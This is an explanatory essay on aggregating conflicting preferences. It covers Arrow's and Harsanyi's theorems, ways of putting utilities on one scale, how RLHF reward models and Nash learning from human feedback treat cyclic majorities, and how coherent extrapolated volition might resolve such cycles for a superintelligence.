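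But lotteries don't fix the size of the unit, which is as arbitrary as the size of a degree Celsius. If we triple group 3's numbers, they become 30 for C, 15 for A and 0 for B. Group 3 still ranks the futures in the same order, and A is still halfway between the other two, so the group makes the same choices between lotteries. Yet the totals are now 31 for C, 25 for A and 19 for B.

The cycle is gone in both cases, but B wins in one and comes last in the other. The switch happens when we multiply group 3's numbers by 1.8, which gives all three futures a total of 19. We can't tell from anything the groups would choose whether the right multiplier is above or below 1.8.

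For this reason, utilities alone don't get around Arrow's theorem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that the impossibility remains if we know everyone's utilities but can't compare them between people. It disappears if we can compare either gains and losses, which is enough for adding up, or levels, meaning who is better off than whom. Level comparisons allow a rule that favours the worst-off group and uses the next worst-off to break ties. With the original numbers, B wins under this rule, because every future leaves some group at 0 and the next lowest score is 9 in B, 5 in A and 1 in C. After the tripling, A wins, so the result of this rule also depends on how we compare utilities between groups.

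### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding up utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved what philosophers now call the aggregation theorem. In the version that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk present, it has three assumptions:

1. Each person's ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
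2. The group's ranking of lotteries satisfies them too.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good for the group. If it is also better for someone, it is better for the group.

It follows that the group must rank lotteries by a weighted sum of people's utilities, with a positive weight for each person.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the proof with a two-person example. Ann hopes for an apple and Bob for a strawberry, and anyone who misses out gets a coconut, which both like least. They compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives both people the fruit they hope for and tails gives both a coconut. In the other, heads gives only Ann her fruit and tails gives only Bob his. Each person has a 50% chance of getting their fruit in either toss, so the third assumption makes the two tosses equally good for the group.

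Because the group also follows expected utility, its values for "both" and "neither" must add up to the same total as its values for "only Ann" and "only Bob". If we set "neither" at zero, the group's value for "both" is its value for Ann's apple plus its value for Bob's strawberry. When only Ann's outcome is uncertain, the group must rank lotteries as she does, so its value for her apple is her own utility times some weight. The same goes for Bob.

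The theorem doesn't say what the weights are. With the three futures, different weights can produce every possible order:

| Weights of groups 1, 2 and 3 | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 15 | 19 | 11 | B-A-C |
| 1, 1, 3 | 25 | 19 | 31 | C-A-B |
| 6, 1, 1 | 65 | 64 | 11 | A-B-C |
| 1, 6, 1 | 15 | 69 | 16 | B-C-A |
| 1, 3, 5 | 35 | 39 | 53 | C-B-A |
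| 10, 1, 10 | 150 | 100 | 101 | A-C-B |

The theorem excludes some mistakes. For example, every group prefers C to the damaged wilderness, so any positive weights rank C higher. But the theorem allows any answer to the question that divides the groups.

Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the second assumption leaves no room for fair chances. Suppose Ann and Bob both need a medicine, but there is only one dose, and giving it to either would be equally good. Tossing a coin seems fairer than giving the dose straight to Ann, but a group that follows expected utility must consider the two options equally good. Anyone who thought a lottery over A, B and C was fair because it gave each group a chance has the same reason to reject this assumption.

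### Do these utilities measure welfare?

Harsanyi took his theorem to support utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total welfare. Sen and the economist John Weymark replied that the numbers in the theorem need not measure welfare. They come from choices between lotteries, so they also reflect people's attitudes to risk. Group 1 may give B a 9 because life in B would be nearly as good as life in A, or because its members are very afraid of ending up in C.

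Suppose everyone's utility is the square root of their welfare, which makes them cautious about risk. Two people with 5 units of welfare each then have a total utility of about 4.5. If one has 10 units and the other has none, total utility is about 3.2. Total welfare is 10 in both cases, so a utilitarian would be indifferent, but the sum in Harsanyi's theorem is higher for the equal split. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk conclude that Sen is right about this. They think the theorem is still important because it ties the group's attitude to inequality to the right attitude to risk in a single life.

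Greaves defends Harsanyi in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. The objection assumes that "welfare" already referred to one definite quantity, which utility might fail to match. Greaves argues that the word probably had no such definite meaning. Similarly, someone who says that one box is twice the size of another could mean its height, surface area or volume, and there is no fact about whether they are right until they choose one. Harsanyi was therefore entitled to choose a measure based on lotteries. But Greaves accepts the separate criticism that the theorem supports only a weighted sum.

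That seems right, and for world states the weights are the bigger problem. The groups' numbers reflect more than their own welfare. Group 3 wants wild nature to survive, perhaps long after its members are dead. If its members would live equally well in all three futures, a sum of welfare would ignore their preference. A designer has to decide whether to add up what people want or how well their lives go, and Harsanyi's theorem works for either.

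### When people disagree about facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to the outcomes of each action. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows how the theorem fails when people assign different probabilities. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green.

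Suppose the robot gives Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Each of them expects 90% of 30, or 27, so both prefer this policy to an even split, which gives them 20. But a robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a sum with fixed weights can't follow this policy. It would give one person the whole cake only if that person had at least two thirds of the total weight, and Alice and Bob can't both have that much.

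Critch and Russell prove that, to avoid policies that both owners would want to replace, the robot must shift weight towards whoever predicted better, as if settling a bet between them. If the weights start equal and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes nine times as large as Bob's, because she thought red was nine times as likely as he did.

It's doubtful whether a system should settle such bets when the stakes are high. Alice and Bob agree on the policy only because they disagree about the cake, a kind of agreement economists call spurious unanimity. Whatever single probability we assign to red, the policy has an expected total of 30, while an even split has 40.

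Refusing to honour it means giving up part of Harsanyi's third assumption. But Philippe Mongin showed in the 1990s that keeping the assumption generally conflicts with giving the group consistent probabilities and utilities of its own. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) finds that even slightly different beliefs can force a planner to follow only one person's preferences. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) adds a second unanimity condition and proves that the planner can then respect everyone only if they all share a single set of probabilities.

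The most sensible response is probably to take utilities from people and probabilities from the best available evidence. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) similarly argues for trying to unify probabilities when the system knows more than the people it serves. Group 2's view that the race into space is reckless may partly be a prediction about accidents. If so, evidence can correct that prediction without changing how much group 2 would like or dislike A itself.

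### Putting everyone on one scale

The simplest way to choose the weights is to give everyone's scale the same range, with 0 for the worst option and 1 for the best. The original numbers already share a range, from 0 to 10, so B wins. Peitler and Schlag derive equal ranges from axioms close to Arrow's. The endpoints are each person's best and worst options, either among those now available or among all possible options, depending on which of Arrow's conditions they relax.

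Equal ranges have an awkward dependence on options that nobody would choose, a problem Arrow noticed in 1951 and *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) restates. Add a future F, in which war has ruined the cities. Groups 1 and 2 consider it as far below their previous worst future as that was below their best, so F is −10 on their old scales. Group 3 considers it exactly as bad as B. Everyone prefers A to F, so F can't win. But groups 1 and 2 now have to fit twice the range into the same 10 points:

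| | A | B | C | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 10 | 9.5 | 5 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 5 | 10 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Group 3 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 19.5 | 20.5 | 0 |

C now wins and B drops behind A. Using all possible futures instead of the available ones would stop the result from changing whenever the list of available futures changes. But the weights would then depend on the worst futures anyone can imagine, and people's opinions about those are probably the least reliable.

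*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues for equal variance instead, which means everyone's numbers should be equally spread out around their average. The paper is mainly about a person who is unsure which moral theory is right, but the mathematics is the same. Its main objection to equal ranges is that they favour anyone who sorts options into just two kinds. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong, and 99% to a form of utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony. With equal ranges, a lie is as bad on the first theory as those ten billion lives are on the second. The 1% theory then wins almost every time, even when a murderer is at the door and a lie would save the person's family.

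Equalizing variance makes little difference for the three futures. Group 3's numbers are slightly less spread out than the others', so its scale grows by about 10%, and the totals become 19 for B, 15.5 for A and 12 for C. Variance also depends on which options are on the list and how much each counts, so a designer who uses it still has to choose the list.

Whatever the method, each person's scale has to stay the same from one choice to the next. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* proves that rescaling for each new set of options can bring cycles back. When the scales are reset for only two options, each person's favourite gets the same lead over the other option, so adding up the numbers is the same as counting votes. A then beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as before.

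A third approach is to measure people's preferences against something outside them. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, define a common unit as a change that everyone wants more of and that, when added in the same amount to two options, never alters anyone's preference between them. They prove that a planner who uses such a unit, treats everyone equally and otherwise meets Arrow's conditions must add up the utilities. They also show that several familiar methods, including Harsanyi's sums and equal ranges, differ only in their choice of unit. For equal ranges, when everyone agrees on the best and worst prizes, the unit is a small shift of probability from the worst prize to the best.

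We can't use lotteries over A, B and C to set a common unit for the groups' preferences. With weights of 1, 1 and 1.8, every lottery over the three has the same total, so whatever makes one group better off makes another worse off. We would have to use something else, such as an extra year of healthy life for everyone. Suppose groups 1 and 2 each think getting their best future instead of their worst is worth ten such years, and group 3 thinks it is worth thirty. This triples group 3's scale, and C wins. But group 3 may have given the higher figure because it cares more about wilderness, or because it cares less about living longer. Using this unit gives group 3 the same extra weight in either case, so choosing it is already a moral decision.

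The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar doubt about equal ranges, which may unfairly count a modest person who is happy with cheap food as no better off than someone satisfied only by caviar. But equal ranges and equal variance both limit the influence of a "utility monster", someone whose preferences are so strong that they would otherwise outweigh everyone else's.

### The incentive to exaggerate

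People who know how the numbers will be used can gain by misreporting them. If the scales have no fixed range, group 3 can claim numbers three times as large. Giving every group the same range prevents that, but groups can still exaggerate within it. If group 1 gives B a 0 instead of a 9, the totals become 15 for A, 11 for C and 10 for B, and group 1 gets its favourite. Group 3 can also gain by giving A a 10 instead of a 5, because A then beats B by 20 to 19 and group 3 avoids its worst future.

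No choice of scales solves this problem completely. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that with any method of putting utilities on one scale, people can sometimes gain by lying about their utilities, unless the method makes somebody a dictator or sometimes picks an outcome that everyone considers worse than another.

Honest mistakes are less of a problem. Pivato (2013), in *Statistical utilitarianism*, shows that in a large enough population with certain statistical regularities, very noisy data about people's utilities and how they compare can be enough to identify the option with the highest total utility, or one close to it. Even the Borda count often does well. But the errors have to average out, and adding more people won't correct a method that understates the feelings of everyone in group 3. The Borda count gives A, B and C a tie, whatever the strengths of preference behind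 the rankings.

### Could a superintelligence skip the vote?

In discussions of AI alignment, some people argue that voting theory will matter little to a superintelligence, because voting is a way to get information from people who may answer strategically, and a superintelligence could look directly at what they want and add it up. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* uses the theorem to argue for summing utilities in a superintelligence's objective. It also argues against adding a separate term for equality, on the grounds that our intuitions about distributing goods are unreliable when we apply them to utility.

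A system with this ability would solve several of the problems above. Nobody would have to report numbers, so lying about them would be pointless (although a group could still gain by teaching its children to want things more intensely). The system could predict how each person would choose between any two lotteries, including lotteries over futures they have never considered. It could replace conflicting beliefs with a single estimate from all the evidence. In the example, it could determine with certainty that group 3 values A halfway between B and C.

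A superintelligence would still need to compare group 3's scale with everyone else's. If there are facts about how much better off one person is than another, it might discover them, and this is the strongest point in favour of the claim. But it would first have to know what to measure. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk discuss several candidates. One is to count the smallest differences in pleasure that a person can notice, which gives more weight to more sensitive people. Another is to measure something physical, such as how fast certain neurons fire, which assumes that the same physical change always matters equally.

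Suppose the system finds that group 3's neurons fire three times as fast at the thought of its favourite future. If the system multiplies group 3's preferences by 3, C wins. If it scales every group's preferences to the same range, B wins, because group 3 gets the same say as everyone else however excitable its members are. Even a perfect brain scan can't show which method is fair, whether to count preferences about wilderness that nobody will ever visit, or whether to give extra weight to people who are badly off.

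Harsanyi thought that people who accept his assumptions must act as if they had made comparisons like this, even when the facts don't settle them. The same applies to a superintelligence. If it gives groups 1 and 2 equal weight and chooses B over C, it has treated group 3's multiplier as at most 1.8, even if its designers never discussed the number.

The designers could ask people to vote on the weights, but that vote may be cyclic too. Weights of 6, 1 and 1 lead to A, equal weights lead to B, and weights of 1, 1 and 3 lead to C. If people know this and care only about the result, their votes on the weights will form the same cycle as their votes on the futures. They could avoid the cycle by agreeing on the weights before anyone knew which future each set would lead to. They would have to do this before the system had worked out everyone's preferences and told them the answer.

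## How language-model training handles cyclic preferences

Developers of language models already turn conflicting preferences into a single objective, though on a much smaller scale than a superintelligence would. The options are a model's possible responses to a prompt, which can include recommendations about the future. Suppose a user asks which future humanity should aim for, and the model can recommend A, B or C. If the people who judge the responses come equally from the three groups, and each prefers the recommendation they agree with more, their majority preferences are cyclic.

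### From comparisons to a single score

RLHF usually has three steps. First, annotators see a prompt with two responses and choose the better one. Developers then fit a reward model to these choices, which gives every response one score. Finally, they train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

The fit normally uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that an annotator prefers response y to response z depends only on the gap between their scores:

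P(y beats z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

An annotator has a 50% chance of preferring the first of two responses if their scores are equal, 73% if the first leads by 1, and 88% if it leads by 2. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Micha, 2025) points out that this model treats annotators as if they all shared the same underlying preferences and disagreed only because of noise. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses the term "mythical user" for the person whose preferences the scores describe.

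No scores can reproduce the cycle of A, B and C, because each response would have to score log 2, or about 0.69, higher than the one it beats by a two-thirds majority. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) illustrates the problem using a cycle with the same majorities. The best possible fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, as it would if nobody cared which future the model recommended.

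### Reward models as Borda counts

With enough data and a free choice of score for each response, a Bradley-Terry fit always ranks responses by their Borda scores. Here, a response's Borda score is its average win rate against responses drawn at random from the pool that annotators compare. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. The fit chooses the scores that minimise

L(r) = −E[P(y beats z) log σ(r(y) − r(z))],

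where E is the average over pairs drawn from the pool. If we change r(y) slightly, L changes in proportion to

E_z[σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y beats z)].

At the minimum this must be zero for every y, so

E_z[P(y beats z)] = E_z[σ(r(y) − r(z))].

The left side is y's actual average win rate, and the right side is the average win rate that the scores predict. The prediction depends only on r(y) and the scores in the pool, and it rises as r(y) rises, so a response with a higher win rate must have a higher score. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published this identity in 1929, in a paper on calculating tournament results.

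In Condorcet's 1785 example, 60 voters produce an uneven cycle. B beats C by 42 votes to 18, C beats A by 35 to 25, and A beats B by 33 to 27.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average win rate against the other two | 48.3% | 57.5% | 44.2% |
| Bradley-Terry score | −0.04 | 0.20 | −0.16 |
| Majority contests won | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The scores rank B first, A second and C last. That agrees with the largest majority but goes against the other two. The ranking B-C-A would have gone against only one.

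Many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair and discard the size of the majority as noise. A response's win rate is then the share of its contests that it wins, so the fit ranks responses by counting wins, as Copeland's rule does. Condorcet's three options each win one contest, so they tie, and so do the recommendations of A, B and C.

### What decides a tie

When the scores should be equal, small chance differences between them can determine what the model recommends. In the ideal case, the trained model's probability of giving response y is proportional to p₀(y)e^(βr(y)), where p₀(y) is the starting model's probability, r(y) is the response's score, and β is larger when the penalty for departing from the starting model is weaker. Suppose the starting model recommends A, B and C equally often, and chance gives C a score 0.05 above the others, which could easily happen with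 2,000 comparisons. The trained model then recommends C 34% of the time if β is 1 and 99% of the time if β is 100.

The choice of responses in the pool can also break the tie, because the Borda count is sensitive to near copies. Suppose half of the responses recommend B in different words, a quarter recommend A, and a quarter recommend C. The average win rates are then 54% for A, 50% for B and 46% for C. A comes first because it beats B, the most common recommendation.

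Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives each response less weight the more near-copies it has in the pool. In this example, the weights would restore the tie between A, B and C. Developers would still have to decide which responses count as similar, and that decision can change the scores.

### When reward-based training follows majorities

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why RLHF works so well in practice despite violating many principles of social choice. They argue that it does respect majorities under mild assumptions. Dong and colleagues give the condition as one evaluator per comparison. Each pair then has a single clear answer, as it does when developers keep only the majority's choice, and the scores can agree with all the answers as long as they contain no cycle.

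However, the majority for each pair may then be just one person. Suppose someone from group 1 compares A with B and chooses A, someone from group 3 compares B with C and chooses C, and someone from group 2 compares C with A and chooses C. These answers fit the ranking C-A-B, so no one could tell from the data that two thirds of people prefer B to C.

The Borda result also has limits. A real reward model calculates all its scores with the same parameters, so they can't be set independently. In the simplest case, the score is a weighted sum of a response's features, and *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), the longer paper behind Micha's summary, notes that no such linear rule can reproduce the Borda count.

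Linear reward models can even go against a unanimous preference. A crude example is a reward model that can detect only the length of a response. If annotators prefer the longer response in most comparisons, the model will score longer responses higher, even in the one comparison where everybody prefers the shorter one. Micha describes an alternative rule, based on Copeland's, that respects unanimous preferences and agrees with every majority whenever a linear score can. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) discusses other differences between voting and RLHF that may affect how the classical theorems apply.

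### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced, does without the single score. Developers train a preference model that looks at two responses together and predicts what share of people prefer the first. Such a model can represent a cycle. They then look for the best policy, where a policy is a set of probabilities for the possible responses. The best policy is the one that does best against its most dangerous rival:

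max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′)

For a single prompt with no penalty for moving away from the starting model, the solution is a maximal lottery. In the original example, the model recommends A, B and C a third of the time each. With Condorcet's voters, it recommends A 60% of the time, B 25% and C 15%, whereas strong reward-based training would make it recommend B almost every time.

This game has too many possible responses to solve directly, so developers use self-play, in which the model competes against its own earlier versions. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that with one such method, the average of all the policies during training approaches the solution. The theorem doesn't cover the final policy, which could still favour one side of a cycle.

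Liu and colleagues show that if no vote is tied and there is no Condorcet winner, a model trained this way gives at least three different responses. They describe this as preserving minority preferences. But if there is a Condorcet winner, the model always gives that response, even if its majorities are narrow.

If 60% of people prefer one of two responses, a policy that matches their preferences gives that response 60% of the time. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that no smooth function of the majority shares can guarantee a unique solution that matches a target like this, even if people's choices fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly.

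Shi and colleagues also found that the method tolerates errors in the size of majorities. It still picks the Condorcet winner if the payoff for a majority is at least as high as for a tie and the payoff for a minority is lower than for a tie. To guarantee a result inside the top cycle, the gain from each majority must also equal the loss from the corresponding minority. Within a cycle, though, the probabilities depend on the size of the majorities, so errors change how often the model gives each response.

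### A test with three colours

In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) tested both approaches on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. The prompt asked for a favourite colour from red, blue and green. For each test they simulated 2,048 comparisons, each time drawing two colours and one person at random and recording which colour that person ranked higher. They then trained one copy of Gemma with a reward model and another with a self-play method that approximates a maximal lottery.

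| Simulated population | Reward-based training | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| 2 people: red-blue; 3 people: blue-red | Blue | Blue |
| 2 people: red-green-blue; 3 people: blue-red-green | Red | Blue |
| 3 people whose rankings form a cycle | Green | About a third each |

In the second population, three of the five people rank blue first, but red has 7 Borda points to blue's 6, so reward-based training chose red. Adding green changed its choice even though nobody changed their mind about red and blue. In the cycle, reward-based training chose green every time, although the preferences don't favour green.

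The results match the theory's predictions and confirm that actual training can behave this way, but they come from one prompt with three one-word answers and simulated people. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also conclude from the first two tests that the lottery method isn't sensitive to irrelevant options. However, both populations in those tests have a Condorcet winner, and a maximal lottery can change when an added option creates a cycle.

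### Why comparisons can't reveal total welfare

If annotators always choose the response they like better, their comparisons don't show how strongly they prefer it, so the comparisons can't determine whether B or C has the highest total.

Real people are less consistent, and this can help, because they are more likely to answer consistently when they care more. Gölz and colleagues assume that each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and prefers x to y with probability

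σ(η(u(x) − u(y))),

where η measures how reliably choices follow utilities. (They call it β.) If one person answered the same question many times, independently, their answers would reveal the gap between the two utilities. But when each answer comes from a different person, the totals can hide a large difference in welfare.

Suppose η is 5 and there are many possible responses. For 2.5% of people, response a is worth 1 and every other response is worth 0. For everyone else, a is worth 0 and every other response is worth 0.01. The 2.5% choose a almost every time, while the rest choose another response over it only about 51% of the time, so every pair of responses splits the vote about evenly. The average utility of a is about 2.5 times that of any other response, but the votes would look the same if another response were in a's place, so no method can identify a from the votes.

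Gölz and colleagues measure such losses by distortion, the ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that the trained model delivers, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 means no loss. For Nash learning it is

(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η))/(1 − e^(−η)),

which is close to η/2 when η is large. If each annotator makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a lower distortion. For reward-based training without a penalty, the distortion is at most the square of this expression, so it grows no faster than η². When η is large, it is also at least about η, or twice the figure for Nash learning.

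| η | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper bound for reward-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

Reward-based training can do much worse when there is a limit on how far the model may move from its starting point. Suppose annotators mostly compare responses a and b with a third response, c, which the starting model almost never gives. Most people love c, like a slightly and get nothing from b, but a tiny minority loves b. Because of that minority, b beats c slightly more often than a does, so b scores higher than a. The limit keeps the model from giving c much more often, and training pushes it towards b, although a has a much higher average utility.

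In cases like this the distortion can grow exponentially with η, while the guarantee for Nash learning stays the same. The example depends on annotators comparing responses that the starting model rarely produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the loss can be when the compared responses come from the starting model itself.

These are worst cases, so they don't show how much welfare current models lose. They also assume that we can compare utilities between people. The advantage of Nash learning here doesn't depend on cycles, because all the votes are tied in the example with response a.

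More informative questions could reduce the loss. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, two comparisons from each annotator are enough to identify the types of people in the population and how common each type is. With only one comparison each, a population in which everyone is indifferent looks the same as one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Response times may also help, because they can indicate how strongly people feel.

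### Keeping a score but adding a cyclic part

Huang and colleagues keep a single score and add a second component for cycles. Their approach relies on a theorem that any set of pairwise preferences, measured in log-odds, splits into a transitive part, made of differences between scores, and a cyclic part that averages out to zero for each option. Log-odds are the gaps in score that the Bradley-Terry formula would need. For Condorcet's voters, the split is as follows (with rounded figures):

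| Contest | Log-odds | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.20 | −0.26 | 0.46 |
| B over C | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| C over A | 0.34 | −0.13 | 0.46 |

The transitive part ranks B first, A second and C last, as the Bradley-Terry fit does. In the original example, where every majority is two thirds, the transitive part is zero and each contest has a cyclic part of 0.69.

One model assigns each response a score and a short list of numbers that determines how it fares in the cyclic part of the preferences. This takes less computation than running a preference model on every pair, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of responses.

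Huang and colleagues first tested it on artificial data in which three responses formed a cycle and a fourth beat them all. It learned this pattern faster and more accurately than an earlier model without a separate score. They then trained it on ordinary preference data and tested it on RewardBench 2, which measures how well a reward model picks the best of four responses. With Gemma 2B, its accuracy was 57.6%, compared with 55.9% for a single score. With the larger Llama 3.1 8B, it was 71.0%, compared with 70.1%.

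The effect on the trained language model was larger in one test. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, its win rate was 46.8%, compared with 40.9% for a model trained with a single score. But the two models' training methods also differed, and AI judges decided which responses won.

These gains don't show that the underlying human preferences were cyclic, because the extra numbers may simply make the model more flexible. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the trained cyclic part may also have captured some transitive preferences.

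Another option is to keep several scores, each for a different part of the population. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that fits a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the observed votes. Three equally weighted scores would exactly match the votes on the three futures. A system that picked one of these scores at random for each conversation would in effect use random dictatorship.

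### The cost of forcing one score

Dong and colleagues study what developers lose by using a single score, and find that more detailed reward models can make the problem worse. A reward model turns each response into a list of numbers, called its representation, and calculates the score from that list, so two responses with the same representation get the same score. If recommendations of A and C have the same representation, the model scores them as one option, and the cycle doesn't appear. A finer representation separates all three options, and then no set of scores can match the cyclic majority preferences.

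A reward model's error therefore has two parts, one from treating different responses as the same and one from preferences that no score can match. Dong and colleagues measured both on joke ratings, sushi rankings and human judgments of chatbot responses. As the representation became more detailed, the error from treating responses as the same shrank and the error from unmatchable preferences grew. The total was often lowest at a medium level of detail. They also show that training the representation and the score together doesn't reliably find that level.

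The second part of the error can be above zero even without a majority cycle, however. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer A to C. The majority ranking is A-B-C, so a single score can agree with every majority. But in a Bradley-Terry model, scores that predict 60% for A over B and 60% for B over C must predict 69% for A over C, so no scores can match all three votes exactly.

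### Do annotators' majorities form cycles?

These studies give very little direct evidence of how often annotators' majorities are cyclic. Huang and colleagues constructed the cycles in their tests, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues simulated theirs. Dong and colleagues used real human judgments but reported errors of fit, not the number of cycles.

Dong and colleagues also cite Liu and colleagues for the claim that cycles become almost certain as the number of annotators grows, but the cited theorem is about a growing number of responses.

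Measuring cycles is difficult because small samples produce them by chance. The table gives the probability that the recorded majorities on three responses form a cycle, if every answer comes from a different randomly chosen person:

| What people prefer | One answer per pair | 101 answers per pair |
|---|---|---|
| No preference: 50% on every pair | 25% | 25% |
| A consistent order: 60% A over B, 60% B over C, 70% A over C | 22% | Less than 0.1% |
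| A real cycle: two thirds on every pair | 33% | More than 99% |

If each pair of responses is judged only once, a cycle among three responses is almost no evidence that the population's majority preferences are cyclic, because a population with a clear order produces such cycles nearly as often. Having the same person judge all three pairs doesn't help, since a consistent person never gives cyclic answers. To detect a real majority cycle, researchers need many annotators to judge each pair, and they need to rule out near-ties.

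Going by the election surveys, cycles are probably rare for requests such as fixing a bug, where most people would agree that some responses are better than others. The surveys are weaker evidence about questions such as which future humanity should aim for.

Chawla and colleagues found that a single language model can produce cyclic preferences when it acts as a judge. If developers train on an AI judge's choices, a cycle in the data may therefore come from that judge's inconsistency rather than from disagreement among judges. Asking the judge more often would reduce random noise but could leave the cycle in place. Only a comparison with many human answers could show whether people's majorities have the same cycle.

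## Proposals for a superintelligence's objective when majorities cycle

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is the best-known proposal for an objective that a superintelligence could pursue on behalf of everyone. Yudkowsky (2004) suggests that the system should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and then act on what those wishes have in common. In one of his examples, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so anyone who wants to help him should give him box B. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom compares several ways of choosing a superintelligence's values. According to Haggstrom (2014), Bostrom seems most inclined to endorse CEV, though only tentatively.

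### What "coherent" means when wishes conflict

Yudkowsky writes that wishes cohere when many people share them strongly and few strongly oppose them. Coherence is "not a simple question of a majority vote", and a weak, confused preference among 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one among 10%. The system also needs only limited agreement to steer away from a particular future, but a lot to steer towards one.

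Under these rules, the system would stop a series of votes from leading to D, the damaged wilderness, because all three groups prefer C to D. The rules work less well for A, B and C. If a strong objection from 10% of people can sometimes block a future, a strong objection from a third of humanity should be able to block almost anything. Of these three futures, group 2 ranks A last, group 3 ranks B last and group 1 ranks C last, so if all the groups feel strongly, they rule out all three.

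Yudkowsky wants the AI to be cautious in such cases. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, it should leave the problem for later, call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess. If the future depends on decisions that humanity hasn't made yet, it should keep the options open. But keeping the options open would favor group 3. Wilderness is hard to restore, so the AI would have to protect it in the meantime, which is much of what that group wants.

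Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* recommends leaving people alone wherever their wishes fail to cohere. If nearly everyone wants an AI not to kill them but they disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the killing and let people choose their own toppings. People can eat different pizzas, but they can't live in A, B and C at the same time. In a closer example from Arbital, two people ask for juice and you can bring only one kind. You look first for a kind that both like. If there isn't one, you pick something that one person likes and the other doesn't mind, and toss a coin to decide who gets their preference. For the three groups, that would mean looking for a compromise first and holding a lottery if there is none.

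Arbital also considers a single person who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. It suggests four ways to help, which we can try on the three groups:

| Help for one person | The same approach with the three groups |
|---|---|
| Offer all three toppings at once and see which one they pick. | Each future gets a third of the first choices. |
| Measure which topping they would enjoy most. | The system must first decide how to compare one group's enjoyment with another's. |
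| Let them choose their own toppings. | The groups hold the same votes again. |
| Explain the circular preference and ask what they would want done about it. | They may accept a compromise or a lottery, or they may disagree about that too. |

The first three approaches work for a person mainly because a person can pick a slice. The fourth is the most promising for groups, since people who understand that no future can win every vote may accept something they would otherwise have rejected.

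Yudkowsky revised his rules about coherence while he was still writing. He worried that if every change needed broad agreement, humanity might never get rid of the programmers' first mistakes. He therefore came to see them as possible features of a good future world. He would keep the rules in the initial procedure only if they didn't make that procedure too hard to change. This leaves the initial procedure without a definite rule for resolving conflicts.

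The discussion site LessWrong describes a version that bases the AI's utility function on the desires that converge. Such a function has to give A, B and C some score, although people's desires about them don't converge. It could score them equally, but then a trivial difference in the resources needed to bring each about would determine which future humanity gets.

### Would the cycle survive if people knew more?

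Extrapolation can remove a cycle. Suppose group 2 learns that expanding into space is much safer than it thought, and changes its ranking from B-C-A to B-A-C. A then beats both B and C, so A is the Condorcet winner.

Better information can also create a cycle. Suppose group 3 starts with the ranking C-B-A because it assumes that slow growth would spare most wild land. B is then the Condorcet winner. Once group 3 learns that industry would gradually cover the planet in B, it switches to C-A-B, which produces the original cycle and makes the majority relation harder to act on.

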